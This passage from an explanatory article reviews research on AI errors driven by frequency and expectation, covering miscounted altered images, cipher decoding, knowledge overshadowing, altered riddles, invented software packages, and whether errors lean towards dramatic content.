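People make similar errors when they have very little time to look. Vo and colleagues showed the animal pictures to 78 people for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. At 0.2 seconds, people counted the legs of altered animals correctly 50% of the time and gave the familiar number 34% of the time. At 2 seconds, they were right 94% of the time and gave the familiar number 5% of the time, so the pictures were clear enough to count from.

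### Backgrounds, longer reasoning and hints

Removing the background raised the models' average accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1% and cut the bias rate from 75.7% to 35.1%. For the animals, this meant cropping the picture to the lower half of the body, which made the species harder to recognise. The gain suggests the rest of the picture prompts the familiar answer, though cropping may also have made the legs easier to find.

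Expectation didn't explain all the errors in these figures. About 7% of answers were wrong without matching the familiar number before the change, and about 27% were afterwards. Correct answers replaced roughly half of the familiar answers that disappeared, and other mistakes replaced the rest.

On a subset of the questions, the accuracy of reasoning models rose to about 40% as the number of reasoning tokens increased, then fell. The bias rate kept falling as the reasoning got longer. The drop in accuracy doesn't show that too much reasoning causes errors, because models may reason for longer on questions that are harder for them. The model o3 used no reasoning tokens on 36% of the questions.

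Hints also reduced familiar answers without always producing correct ones. Vo and colleagues showed two models labelled examples of a normal and an altered animal, then warned them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. For o4-mini, the bias rate fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. Because o4-mini mostly replaced the familiar number with another wrong one, a strong prior can't fully explain its failure.

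### Where the error arises

A vision-language model usually has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, and a language model, which writes the answer. If the encoder doesn't register the extra leg, the language model can't count it. Vo and colleagues tested for this by probing, which means training a simple classifier on a network's internal activity to see what information that activity contains.

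They used a small version of the open model LLaVA-OneVision, whose language model has only 0.5 billion parameters. The classifier had to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals, or pictures of four rectangles from pictures of five. Guessing would be right half the time:

| Source of the answer | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the vision encoder's output | 95.3% | 99.4% |
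| Classifier after conversion for the language model | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Classifier on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

The full model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects. But the classifier could still usually tell four legs from five at the language model's last layer, so the information was mostly still there and the model failed to use it in its answer.

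A successful probe doesn't show that the network has counted the legs. The classifier learned from 5,598 labelled pictures and only had to choose between two options. An image generator had added the fifth legs, so the classifier may have relied partly on traces of the editing. The rectangles avoid this problem. They also have no familiar number, yet the model still did poorly on them, so some of its trouble with legs may be a general weakness at turning visual information into a count. The model is also much smaller than the five in the main test, so their errors could have different causes.

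In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and changed the words in the prompt. Their dataset has 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, covering 379 subjects from parrots to cottages. They kept most of the numbers small to make counting easy. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones.

Each multiple-choice question offered four numbers, including the right one and the usual one. If the models had chosen evenly among the wrong options, a third of their errors would have been the usual number, but 77% were. The share was about 74% when the models had to supply a number themselves, so the answer options didn't create the pattern.

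Alzahrani and colleagues then replaced the subject's name with a generic word, asking about "this animal" instead of "this parrot", for example. Accuracy and bias hardly changed, so the name was not needed to trigger the expectation. Recognising the subject in the picture was probably enough. The results from VLMBias fit this explanation, since its questions about animals never named the species.

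Alzahrani and colleagues also infer that the knowledge itself must come from the vision side, but the experiment doesn't establish that. A picture of a parrot could lead the language model to use what it learned from text about parrots, even if the question never mentions one. The generic wording tests what triggers the expectation, and the probing tests whether the visual information survives, but neither shows where in the network the usual number comes from.

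Names can still affect accuracy. When Vo and colleagues added names to the VLMBias questions, o4-mini's accuracy on the chess tasks fell from 44% to 16%. The animal results didn't change, but nearly all of those answers were already the familiar number, so there was little room for a further effect.

Other results from CounterCount suggest that recognition explains only part of the error. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which raised average accuracy by 4.3 points. The subject often remained recognisable from those parts, so this gain may understate the effect of recognition. Telling the models that some pictures had unrealistic counts also raised accuracy by 4.3 points.

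The researchers also measured attention to different parts of the picture. In two models, the parts to be counted received 20% and 35% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Increasing attention to those parts raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 14 models. This is better evidence than the correlation that attention affects accuracy, but the effect is small compared with the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered pictures. It is also probably a little inflated, because they chose the best of 12 settings for each model after seeing the results.

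The type of change mattered more, with models giving the usual number for about 65% of the pictures with something removed but only 22% to 36% of those with something added. A missing leg leaves only a gap, so it gives less visible evidence against the usual number than an extra tail does. The subject mattered too. The models gave the usual number for 73% of altered insects and similar creatures but only 9% of altered buildings, perhaps partly because insects have a fixed number of legs while houses vary in their number of chimneys.

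### How newer models score

Vo and colleagues also tested two models from 2025 on VLMBias. GPT-5 scored 30.7% and Grok-4 scored 17.7%. GPT-5 improved unevenly, answering 85% of the chess questions correctly but only 5% of the animal questions.

CounterCount includes models from mid-2026. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on the ordinary pictures, the highest of the 16 models, but only 47.5% on the altered ones. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), did better on the altered pictures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored below the best open models. People scored 97.5%, although this figure is based on the majority answer of 25 people per picture, who had all passed a test that included altered pictures.

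These models ran with reasoning switched off, so the scores may understate what the best systems of late 2026 can do. Switching reasoning on raised four open models' accuracy on the altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points. The scores also aren't directly comparable with those on VLMBias, which uses different pictures and doesn't give models a list of numbers to choose from.

Training a model to locate each item may improve its counting more than making it larger. Moondream-2B, which has two billion parameters, counts by listing the coordinates of every item it finds. It counted correctly for 74% of the altered animals in VLMBias, while the five much larger commercial models averaged 2%. Asking those models to locate each leg before counting raised their average by less than one percentage point.

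## Text: likely answers that displace correct ones

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, which internet forums call rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy". Moving every letter back by the same number of places decodes the message. This procedure is the same for every message and has exactly one right answer, so it shouldn't matter how common the hidden sentence is. Unlike a photograph, which may show an extra leg unclearly, the encoded message contains everything needed to decode it. If a model still does better on common sentences, ambiguity in the input can't be the reason.

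In Bayesian terms, the evidence rules out every output but one, so an ideal decoder would not need a prior. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted that language models would use one anyway. A model learns the relation between cipher and message imperfectly, so several outputs remain possible, and it tends to pick the one that is most probable as text.

They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with three sets of sentences. The high-probability set came from a news site. For the medium set, they replaced some words with unlikely ones that still fitted the grammar, and for the low set they also shuffled the words. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the high-probability sentences and 13% of the low-probability ones. The enciphered texts were about equally improbable in all three sets, so the input's probability doesn't explain the gap.

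GPT-4 showed the same weakness in other tasks with one right answer. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a high-probability sentence and 53% when it was not. It counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% when the answer was 29. Ku and colleagues attribute this gap to 30 being more common in ordinary text.

These figures show when the model fails but not what it writes instead. To find out, McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences and replaced one word in each with a similarly spelled word that was grammatical but unlikely. For example, when the altered sentence was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Both models restored the common wording more often than they decoded the altered wording correctly. If GPT-4 had instead miscounted by one place when shifting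 the last letter of "owl", it would have written "owm" or "owk".

The prior had even more influence on ciphers that GPT-4 had barely learned. With a shift of 10, which is rare online, its answers were on average 68.4 character edits away from the right ones, compared with 3.4 for rot-13. Many of these answers were famous sayings. For example, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities who had founded a university and a newspaper as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. These quotations resemble the stock phrases that Whisper writes over silence, except that GPT-4 had a clear input and could not use it.

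### What reasoning changes

The follow-up paper *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to work through a problem before answering. The model decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is wider, at 45 percentage points compared with 38. The model also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the right answer was improbable.

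Reasoning helped more with unusual tasks than with unusual answers. GPT-4 correctly formed an acronym from the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%, although it used far more tokens on the second-letter version. Some of the gap between common and unusual versions of a task returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was more reliable at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse.

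*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) also found that models handled shift ciphers better when the text was English words than when it was nonsense. However, GPT-4o and o1-preview both date from 2024, so it is uncertain how large the effect on ciphers is in current models. More recent evidence comes from riddles and software, but there the competing answer is specific memorized content, not just a more natural sentence.

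### A frequent fact in place of a rarer one

Asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model named Kim Jong Un. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls errors like this "knowledge overshadowing", in which a more common association displaces the one the question calls for. "North Korea" is strongly associated with Kim, and adding "singer" was not enough to rule him out.

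To measure the effect, they consider two groups of training statements that share most of their wording, $X$. Statements in the common group add the distinctive words $x_a$ and lead to the answer $Y_a$. Those in the rare group add $x_b$ and lead to $Y_b$. The relative hallucination rate is

$$R = \frac{p(Y_a \mid X, x_b)}{p(Y_a \mid X, x_a)}$$

The numerator is how often the model gives the common answer when that answer is wrong, and the denominator is how often it gives the common answer when that answer is right. If $R$ is 0, the common answer never displaces the rare one. If $R$ is 1, the model gives the common answer equally often in both cases, as if it ignored the distinctive words. Unlike accuracy, $R$ counts only the errors in which the model gives the common answer.

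Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on statements made of randomly chosen tokens, which let them control exactly how often each statement appeared. No statement in the data was false. They varied the ratio $P$ of common to rare statements from 2:1 to 100:1 and report that

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants. Every doubling of the ratio therefore adds the same amount to $R$, so going from 50:1 to 100:1 has as much effect as going from 2:1 to 4:1. They report the same kind of relation for the size of the model and for the length of the whole prompt relative to its distinctive words. A single decisive word is easier to overlook in a long question than in a short one.

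They then used these curves to predict errors in models fine-tuned on made-up facts in ordinary language. Although the curves were derived from random tokens, the predictions were good, with an average error of 8.0% of the true rate. For a true rate of 50%, a typical prediction would be 46% or 54%.

The formula can only describe a middle range of ratios, though, because the logarithm grows without limit and is negative when $P$ is below $P_c$, while $R$ can't be negative and shouldn't go much above 1. The finding that larger models overshadow more is less certain outside the experiment. It comes from models of several families, all trained on the same small artificial dataset, and a large model trained on much of the web may also retain more of the rare facts.

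For large commercial models, Zhang and colleagues give only single examples. GPT-4o gave a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive when the box was opened. When they described the contents of the box at greater length, it gave 50%, the usual answer for a cat that was alive at the start.

They also tried to reduce the effect by changing how the model chooses its words. Their method finds the words that the model seems to be neglecting, masks them, and records how probable each continuation is without them. It then scores each continuation $y$ by

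$$\log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X')$$

where $X$ now stands for the full prompt and $X'$ for the masked one. This removes much of the advantage that a continuation has simply from being common. On a test with proverbs, it raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters from 28.8% to 41.9%. The model must have been making some use of the neglected words, or there would have been nothing to amplify. But it still failed on most of the test, so the prior may not have been its only problem.

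Questions about real people and places give a more mixed picture. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six models, including ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5), who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured the popularity of each answer by the number of Wikipedia pages in different languages for that person or place. These are the median popularity scores for the questions that ChatGPT got wrong:

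| Question | Popularity of the right answer | Popularity of ChatGPT's answer | Distinct answers per 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film's director | 21 | 5 | 79 |
| Song's performer | 31.5 | 39 | 82 |
| Player's birthplace | 75 | 186 | 13 |

For birthplaces, ChatGPT mostly defaulted to a few well-known cities. Real birthplaces also cluster in large cities, so we would expect some concentration even from good guesses. For films, it did the opposite, usually naming directors much more obscure than the real ones.

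Ni and colleagues describe hallucinated answers as "far from random" and report that roughly 40% to 70% of them were more popular than the right answer. But if popularity had no influence and wrong answers came from the same pool as right ones, about half would be more popular, so only the upper end of that range is evidence of a lean towards popular answers. Another 20% to 40% of the wrong answers appeared with the subject of the question more often than the right answer did, such as a film's producer in place of its director. Even an obscure name can displace the right answer if it often appears near the subject.

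### Old answers to altered riddles

A well-known riddle asks what has keys but can't open locks, and the answer is a piano. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed it to ask what has keys and can open locks, which makes a locksmith a correct answer and rules out a piano. They altered 30 riddles this way, giving each a plain answer while keeping the look of a riddle. Nine models answered every question ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each.

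The models were right on 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. People did the opposite, with 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Results for five of the models are below:

| Model | Originals recalled nearly word for word | Correct on originals | Correct on altered riddles |
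|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

The better a model remembered a particular riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that the memory that helps with the original also hurts on the altered version, since a generally weak model would do worse on both. But memory doesn't make the error inevitable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same share of riddles, but Gemini solved more than twice as many of the altered ones.

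In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models applied some trick or non-literal reading. This category includes tricks other than the original one, so the figure doesn't measure how often the models repeated the old answer. The answer key also has at least one weak item. A riddle that begins "Railroad Crossing" asks whether you can spell "that" without any R's, and the altered version asks the same about T's. The official answer to the altered version is no, because "that" contains a T, but this answer still depends on the original wordplay.

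Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that looking for a trick is reasonable, since nearly every question online that looks like a riddle has one. They reply that the models still failed to check whether this question needed a trick. Both points seem right. Like the speech recogniser in the call centre, the models follow a policy that suits only the mix of cases in their training data.

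None of the nine models used an extended reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the same models might do considerably better with time to reason. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. It tested eleven models from 2025 or earlier on 25 classic logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models did well on the originals, and the best were nearly perfect, but accuracy dropped sharply on the altered puzzles. Prompts that asked for structured reasoning helped but did not close the gap. Many errors repeated the original solution. Others came from overcomplicating a puzzle that had become simple, and the frequency of the original solution explains these errors less directly.

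### Software packages that don't exist

Chatbots that write code often tell the user to install a package, which is ready-made software from a public registry. Some of these packages don't exist, like the invented Rust crates that Zheng and colleagues found. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models. The models invented 19.7% of the 2.23 million package names they gave.

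To see whether the inventions recurred, the researchers randomly chose 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. They did this with four models and Python code. The results were strongly divided:

| How often the same invented name came back in ten runs | Share of names |
|---|---|
| Every time | 43% |
| More than once (including every time) | 58% |
| Never | 39% |

If models picked invented names evenly from the enormous number of possible ones, almost none would recur. The sample favours persistent names, because a name that appears in nearly every answer is more likely to turn up in the first run than one that appears in 1% of answers. The figures therefore overstate how persistent a typical name that a model might invent is. They are still relevant to a programmer who has just received an invented name and wants to know whether asking again would reveal that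 it was invented.

In Spracklen and colleagues' tests, restricting the models to their most probable tokens slightly increased the share of invented names. An invented name is often the model's most probable continuation, rather than the result of sampling an improbable token.

It is less obvious how training frequency could produce the name of a package that never existed. Only 0.17% of the invented names belonged to deleted packages, and another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that the models had offered for Python. Slight misspellings don't explain the 48.6% that were at least six character edits away from any real package. The models may be combining familiar parts or using an informal name. One recurring example is "huggingface-cli", where the correct form is "huggingface[cli]".

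Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the main test with the same prompts on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names. This is little better than the 5.2% average for the commercial models of 2024, although the one open model in the new test did no worse than the others. Churilov ran each prompt only once, so there is no new figure for how often a model repeats an invented name, but 104 of the invented names came up in all five models.

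Attackers can exploit predictable invented names by registering them and filling the packages with malicious code. This has been rare so far. Churilov followed 2,282 invented names for about six months, and people registered 25 of them, at least one with malware. But such a package could spread widely. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that the researcher Bar Lanyado tested the idea by publishing a harmless package called "huggingface-cli" and recorded 30,000 downloads in three months.

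### Errors that frequency doesn't explain

Some errors take their content from the wording of the prompt. When GPT-4 decoded messages with a shift of 2, it turned "This decision was influenced by the political climate" into "This decryption was engineered by the programming language". "Decryption" is much rarer than "decision", so the general frequency of words can't explain the change. McCoy and colleagues point out that the instructions mentioned ciphers and decoding, and that this vocabulary influenced the answer.

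A task's rarity can also make a model fail without determining which wrong answer it gives. GPT-4 correctly multiplied a number by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, in 33% of cases. It never succeeded at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31, although the arithmetic is no harder. Given 328, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The Celsius formula would have given 622.4, so GPT-4 didn't simply substitute it for the rarer one.

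Long calculations give a model more chances to slip, so a study of how a task's frequency affects accuracy needs to separate the two effects. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses shift ciphers because the number of decoding steps and the frequency of the shift vary separately. The common shifts are 1 and 3, which appear in tutorials, and 13, which forums use to hide spoilers. Shifts of 12 and 13 need nearly the same amount of counting, but 13 is more than 100 times as common online. If a model does much better at 13 than at 12, frequency is the likely reason. If it does worse at one rare shift than at another that needs fewer steps, slips are the more likely reason.

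The wrong letters can also help show why a model made an error. Slips in the procedure should often produce letters close to the right ones and strings that aren't words, while a preference for common text should produce real words in plausible sentences. Accuracy alone can fail to distinguish these causes. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, accuracy generally fell between the first and third characters of the answer. The paper links this to models' preference for probable tokens, but a procedure that becomes less reliable as it goes on would give the same result.

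When a model lacks the relevant knowledge, by contrast, there may be no strong competitor to displace the correct answer. In the theory of Kalai and colleagues, a model that hasn't learned someone's birthday has little basis for favoring one date over another. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes wrong answers associated with the subject of the question from those that are not. With Llama 3 8B, the associated errors arose mainly for popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. In the least popular of three groups, only 5% of the answers were correct, 1% were associated errors, and almost all the rest were errors with no such association.

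A study of factual questions should therefore compare a wrong answer with other plausible wrong answers, not only with the right one. If a model doesn't know where a player was born and frequency drives its guesses, it should name Chicago far more often than Toledo, whatever the right answer is. If no candidate dominates, its guesses should be spread over many towns. Researchers who control the training data, as Zhang and colleagues did, can also make the competing fact more common while leaving the question unchanged. If that fact then makes up a larger share of the errors, frequency is the cause.

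## Do errors lean towards dramatic content?

Some of the most striking errors are violent or sexual. After a speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller". After another speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, it added that he "killed a number of people". Multilingual translation systems have produced toxic phrases from harmless sentences. These examples suggest that errors lean towards drama, meaning violence, sex, danger, illness or strong emotion. But shocking examples alone can't show that errors are more dramatic on average than the same model's correct output.

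### What the 38% figure counts

In the main evidence from speech recognition, Koenecke and colleagues found that 38% of Whisper's hallucinated transcripts contained some kind of harm. Much of this harm is not dramatic, such as false associations, which include invented names, and false authority, which includes thanks to viewers and a link to the made-up website SnowBibbleDog.com. Without false authority, the share would be between 30% and 32%. The category closest to drama is violence, at 19%, and even this includes an added remark that some men are homeless.

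The 19% also has no baseline, because Koenecke and colleagues didn't apply their categories to correctly transcribed sentences. The same labels might fit 10% of those or 40%. Many of the speakers were retelling fairy tales or describing pictures of mishaps, such as a ball going through a window or a cat stuck in a tree, and a model that continues such stories sensibly will produce some accidents and injuries. Others talked about their own lives. One said that his wife, Angela, had called the doctor and made an appointment, which would probably have counted as a false association if Whisper had invented it.

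When a recording contains no speech, Whisper's most common hallucinations are polite phrases. More than a third were "thank you" or thanks for watching. Barański and colleagues also quote a profane threat of violence, which they say could be catastrophic in real use. It isn't among the common outputs they list, whereas "thank you" appeared about 30,000 times. The interview study probably missed many of these polite phrases because it excluded hallucinations that were the same in both runs. Violence therefore probably makes up less than 19% of all Whisper's hallucinations in these interviews.

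### Passing a story along a chain

Another way to look for a lean is to start a transmission chain with a text that has both dramatic and ordinary content and see which survives. In a transmission chain, a model rewrites a text, a fresh copy of the model rewrites the result, and so on. Psychologists have long run such chains with people, who tend to pass on some kinds of content more than others.

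Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, repeated five of these human experiments with the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They asked it to shorten a story, omitting information if necessary, then gave it its own summary with the same request. They ran five chains per experiment, mostly of three steps, and had registered their predictions in advance. The table gives the extra share of the favoured content that survived, based on their statistical model:

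| Favoured content | Compared with | Extra share retained |
|---|---|---|
| Fits gender stereotypes | Contradicts them | 6 points |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 points |
| Social information, such as an affair with a professor | Non-social information, such as the weather | 32 points |
| Threats, such as a shoe strap that can sprain ankles | Other negative or neutral product information | 52 points |
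| Negative but not threatening product information | Neutral product information | 7 points |
| Negative, social or biologically strange events in creation myths | Other content in the myths | 8 points |

All six differences are in the predicted direction, and most of the change appeared in the first summary. This is the best experimental evidence for a lean towards drama, but most of it concerns what ChatGPT left out. For example, a summary can keep an affair and drop the weather without stating anything false.

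One result concerns added content. A story about a girl's journey to Australia included ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her. ChatGPT mostly interpreted such details negatively. This is close to a hallucination, because the story didn't say he was a thief. But the result comes from a single story, in which other unpleasant events may have made theft the more natural reading.

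These details may also have survived because they were important. An affair with a professor matters more to most plots than the weather does, and a friend who is thinking of buying running shoes should hear about sprained ankles. A good summary would keep both, even if its writer had no taste for drama. *From Storytelling to Facebook*, a study of human retelling, controls for this better by using pairs of stories that differ in one detail. For example, one version of a report on a hospital outbreak traces it to contaminated faeces and the other doesn't. For each of three kinds of content (negative, disgusting and threatening), 60 chains of three people passed on the version with the striking detail and 60 passed on the neutral one. The same design would work with language models.

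### Chains that drift towards the bland

Longer chains with later models mostly drift the other way. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains with six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. They started from 20 human-written texts and told the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Automatic tools scored each version for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

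The researchers looked for attractors, values towards which a property moves wherever it starts. They fitted a straight line that predicts a property's value at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

$$x_{\text{end}} = I + s\,x_{\text{start}}$$

If $s$ is between -1 and 1, applying the formula repeatedly gives values that approach $I/(1-s)$, the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is $1-s$. Suppose positivity is measured on a scale from -1 to 1, with $I = 0.4$ and $s = 0.2$. A thoroughly negative text, at -1, moves to 0.2 after one chain and 0.44 after a second, approaching 0.5. The starting text has little effect on the result because $s$ is so small.

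Toxicity had the strongest attractors and fell quickly to nearly zero. Positivity hardly changed when the models only rephrased. Taking inspiration from a text or continuing it produced more positive texts than rephrasing did, although the smaller Llama 3 model settled at a lower level of positivity than most of the others. The "continue" task is the most relevant to invented sentences, since Whisper also seems to continue the speaker's story. If models had a general tendency towards dramatic content, it should have appeared in that task. But the toxicity tool measures rude or disrespectful language, so a description of a murder in polite language could score close to zero.

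Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, measured emotion more directly. They told Gemini 3.0 Flash to pass on the important parts of a text to the next AI agent, and did this 100 times in a row. The texts included five social media posts in which someone leaves a job and moves to Seattle, each written with a different emotion. After 100 steps, one more copy of the model rewrote the text for a human reader. They ran 100 chains for each post, and an AI judge identified the main emotion:

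| Emotion of the original post | Still the main emotion after 100 steps | After the rewrite for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Disgust mostly turned into hope (61%) or anxiety (33%). Anger and anxiety persisted among the AI agents but often became hope when the reader was a person. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the model has learned to treat being helpful as being positive. They didn't compare the model with a version that lacked this training, so their explanation remains a guess.

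In a separate experiment, the strength of emotion also fell. The most excited of five posts dropped from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale. The second most excited, which included both "thrilled" and "terrified", dropped from 5.05 to 1.50 and became slightly negative overall, a small exception to the drift towards the positive.

These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Acerbi and Stubbersfield. A summary can keep the theft of a handbag but describe it calmly, so threatening facts could survive while strong emotion fades. The models and instructions also differed, and none of these studies ran the 2023 stories through the 2026 procedure. The chains do show that repeated processing doesn't make every text more dramatic.

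Other chain experiments found distortion but do not show whether it made the text more or less dramatic. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, passed ten stories along chains of 15 agents. Human judges found a change in meaning in 45.5% of the messages from GPT-3.5 and 9.5% of those from GPT-4. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles, which gradually became less accurate.

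### Summaries that claim too much

Exaggeration is similar to drama but milder, and there is good evidence of it in models' summaries of science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They called a conclusion broad if it described a result as true of a whole category without saying how many of its members, put the result in the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, the claim that bariatric surgery "is associated with" less cancer is broader than the claim that it "was associated" with less cancer among the adults in one study.

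Errors with no lean should make narrow conclusions broad about as readily as they make broad ones narrow. A raw count would be misleading, because only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had broad conclusions to begin with, which left 80 that a summary could broaden. The following rates allow for this. They are for summaries written in response to a simple request:

| Model | Narrow conclusions that became broad | Broad conclusions that became narrow |
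|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 of 80 (89%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 of 80 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 of 80 (36%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 of 80 (33%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 of 80 (28%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 80 (18%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

Llama 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o clearly lean towards broad claims. Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows almost no lean, so the lean is not an inevitable result of summarising with a language model. The results for the models in between are less certain because there were only 20 broad abstracts. The lean is also not simply copied from expert summarisers. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 100 full medical articles with summaries by the specialists who write *NEJM Journal Watch*, and the summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as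 high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the specialists' summaries.

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with the simple request, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect, but didn't test, that training on people's ratings contributes to the problem, because raters may prefer confident answers that apply widely.

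Many broad claims are reassuring rather than dramatic. One trial found that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" extra heartbeats of a certain kind than avoiding caffeine. GPT-3.5's summary turned this into a general statement that coffee doesn't significantly increase them. Another trial found that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and Llama 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option". A doctor who relied on that sentence could do more harm than a reader who came across the blood-soaked stroller, because the stroller is obviously wrong. A model can therefore lean towards severe errors without leaning towards dramatic ones, or the reverse.

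### Three explanations for dramatic errors

Drama may be common in the training text. Novels and news reports contain far more crime and disaster than most people's days do, so a model that copied their proportions exactly would seem biased towards drama. Acerbi and Stubbersfield, who didn't examine the training data, explain their results this way. People prefer to pass on negative and threatening stories, so those stories spread and the model learns from them. The relevant frequency is also how often drama follows similar passages, rather than how often it appears in the whole corpus. Accidents, for example, are probably more common after a sentence about the fire department than after one about peanut butter.

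Greedy decoding could also make a model produce dramatic content more often than it appears in the training text. In a simplified case, if 60% of the continuations of a passage in the training text involve an injury, the model will produce an injury every time, and if only 20% do, it will never produce one. Greedy decoding can therefore make errors more or less dramatic than the training text, depending on which kind of continuation is most common in that context. When the audio is silent, it favours polite phrases.

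Later training can also change the balance, usually towards calmer content. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), a study of stories by GPT-4o-mini, notes that developers use this training to steer models away from themes that are often central to novels. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after such training and found that the attractors for toxicity and positivity hardly moved, though the pull towards low toxicity seemed to strengthen. The published Whisper models were trained to transcribe and translate speech, with no comparable training to make them inoffensive. Evidence that chatbots drift towards bland content may therefore not apply to speech recognisers or older translation systems.

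The remaining explanation is that people notice dramatic errors more. If a share $p$ of all errors is dramatic, and people are $k$ times as likely to notice and report a dramatic error as any other, then the dramatic share of the reported errors is

$$\frac{kp}{kp + (1-p)}$$

If, hypothetically, 5% of errors are dramatic and people report them ten times as often as other errors ($k = 10$), 34% of the reported errors will be dramatic. None of the studies cited here measured $k$, but it is probably greater than 1, because people are more likely to repeat a story about an invented killing than one about an invented "okay". Selective reporting can't explain the 19% figure for violence, because Koenecke and colleagues categorised every hallucination they had confirmed. It could explain much of the impression from news stories and lists of examples that errors tend to be dramatic.

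### A comparison that would decide

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to grade three kinds of text for severity: a model's inventions, its correct output from the same setting, and passages from its training data that follow similar text. The passages should be about equally long, and the graders shouldn't know which kind they are reading. The average scores would then point to different explanations:

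| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Inventions score about the same as the training passages, and both score higher than correct output | Drama is frequent in the training text |
| Inventions score higher than the training passages | The model favours drama beyond its frequency |
| Inventions score no higher than correct output, but well-known examples do | People notice dramatic errors more |

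More than one explanation could be partly right. For instance, inventions could score slightly above the training passages while the well-known examples score far above both.

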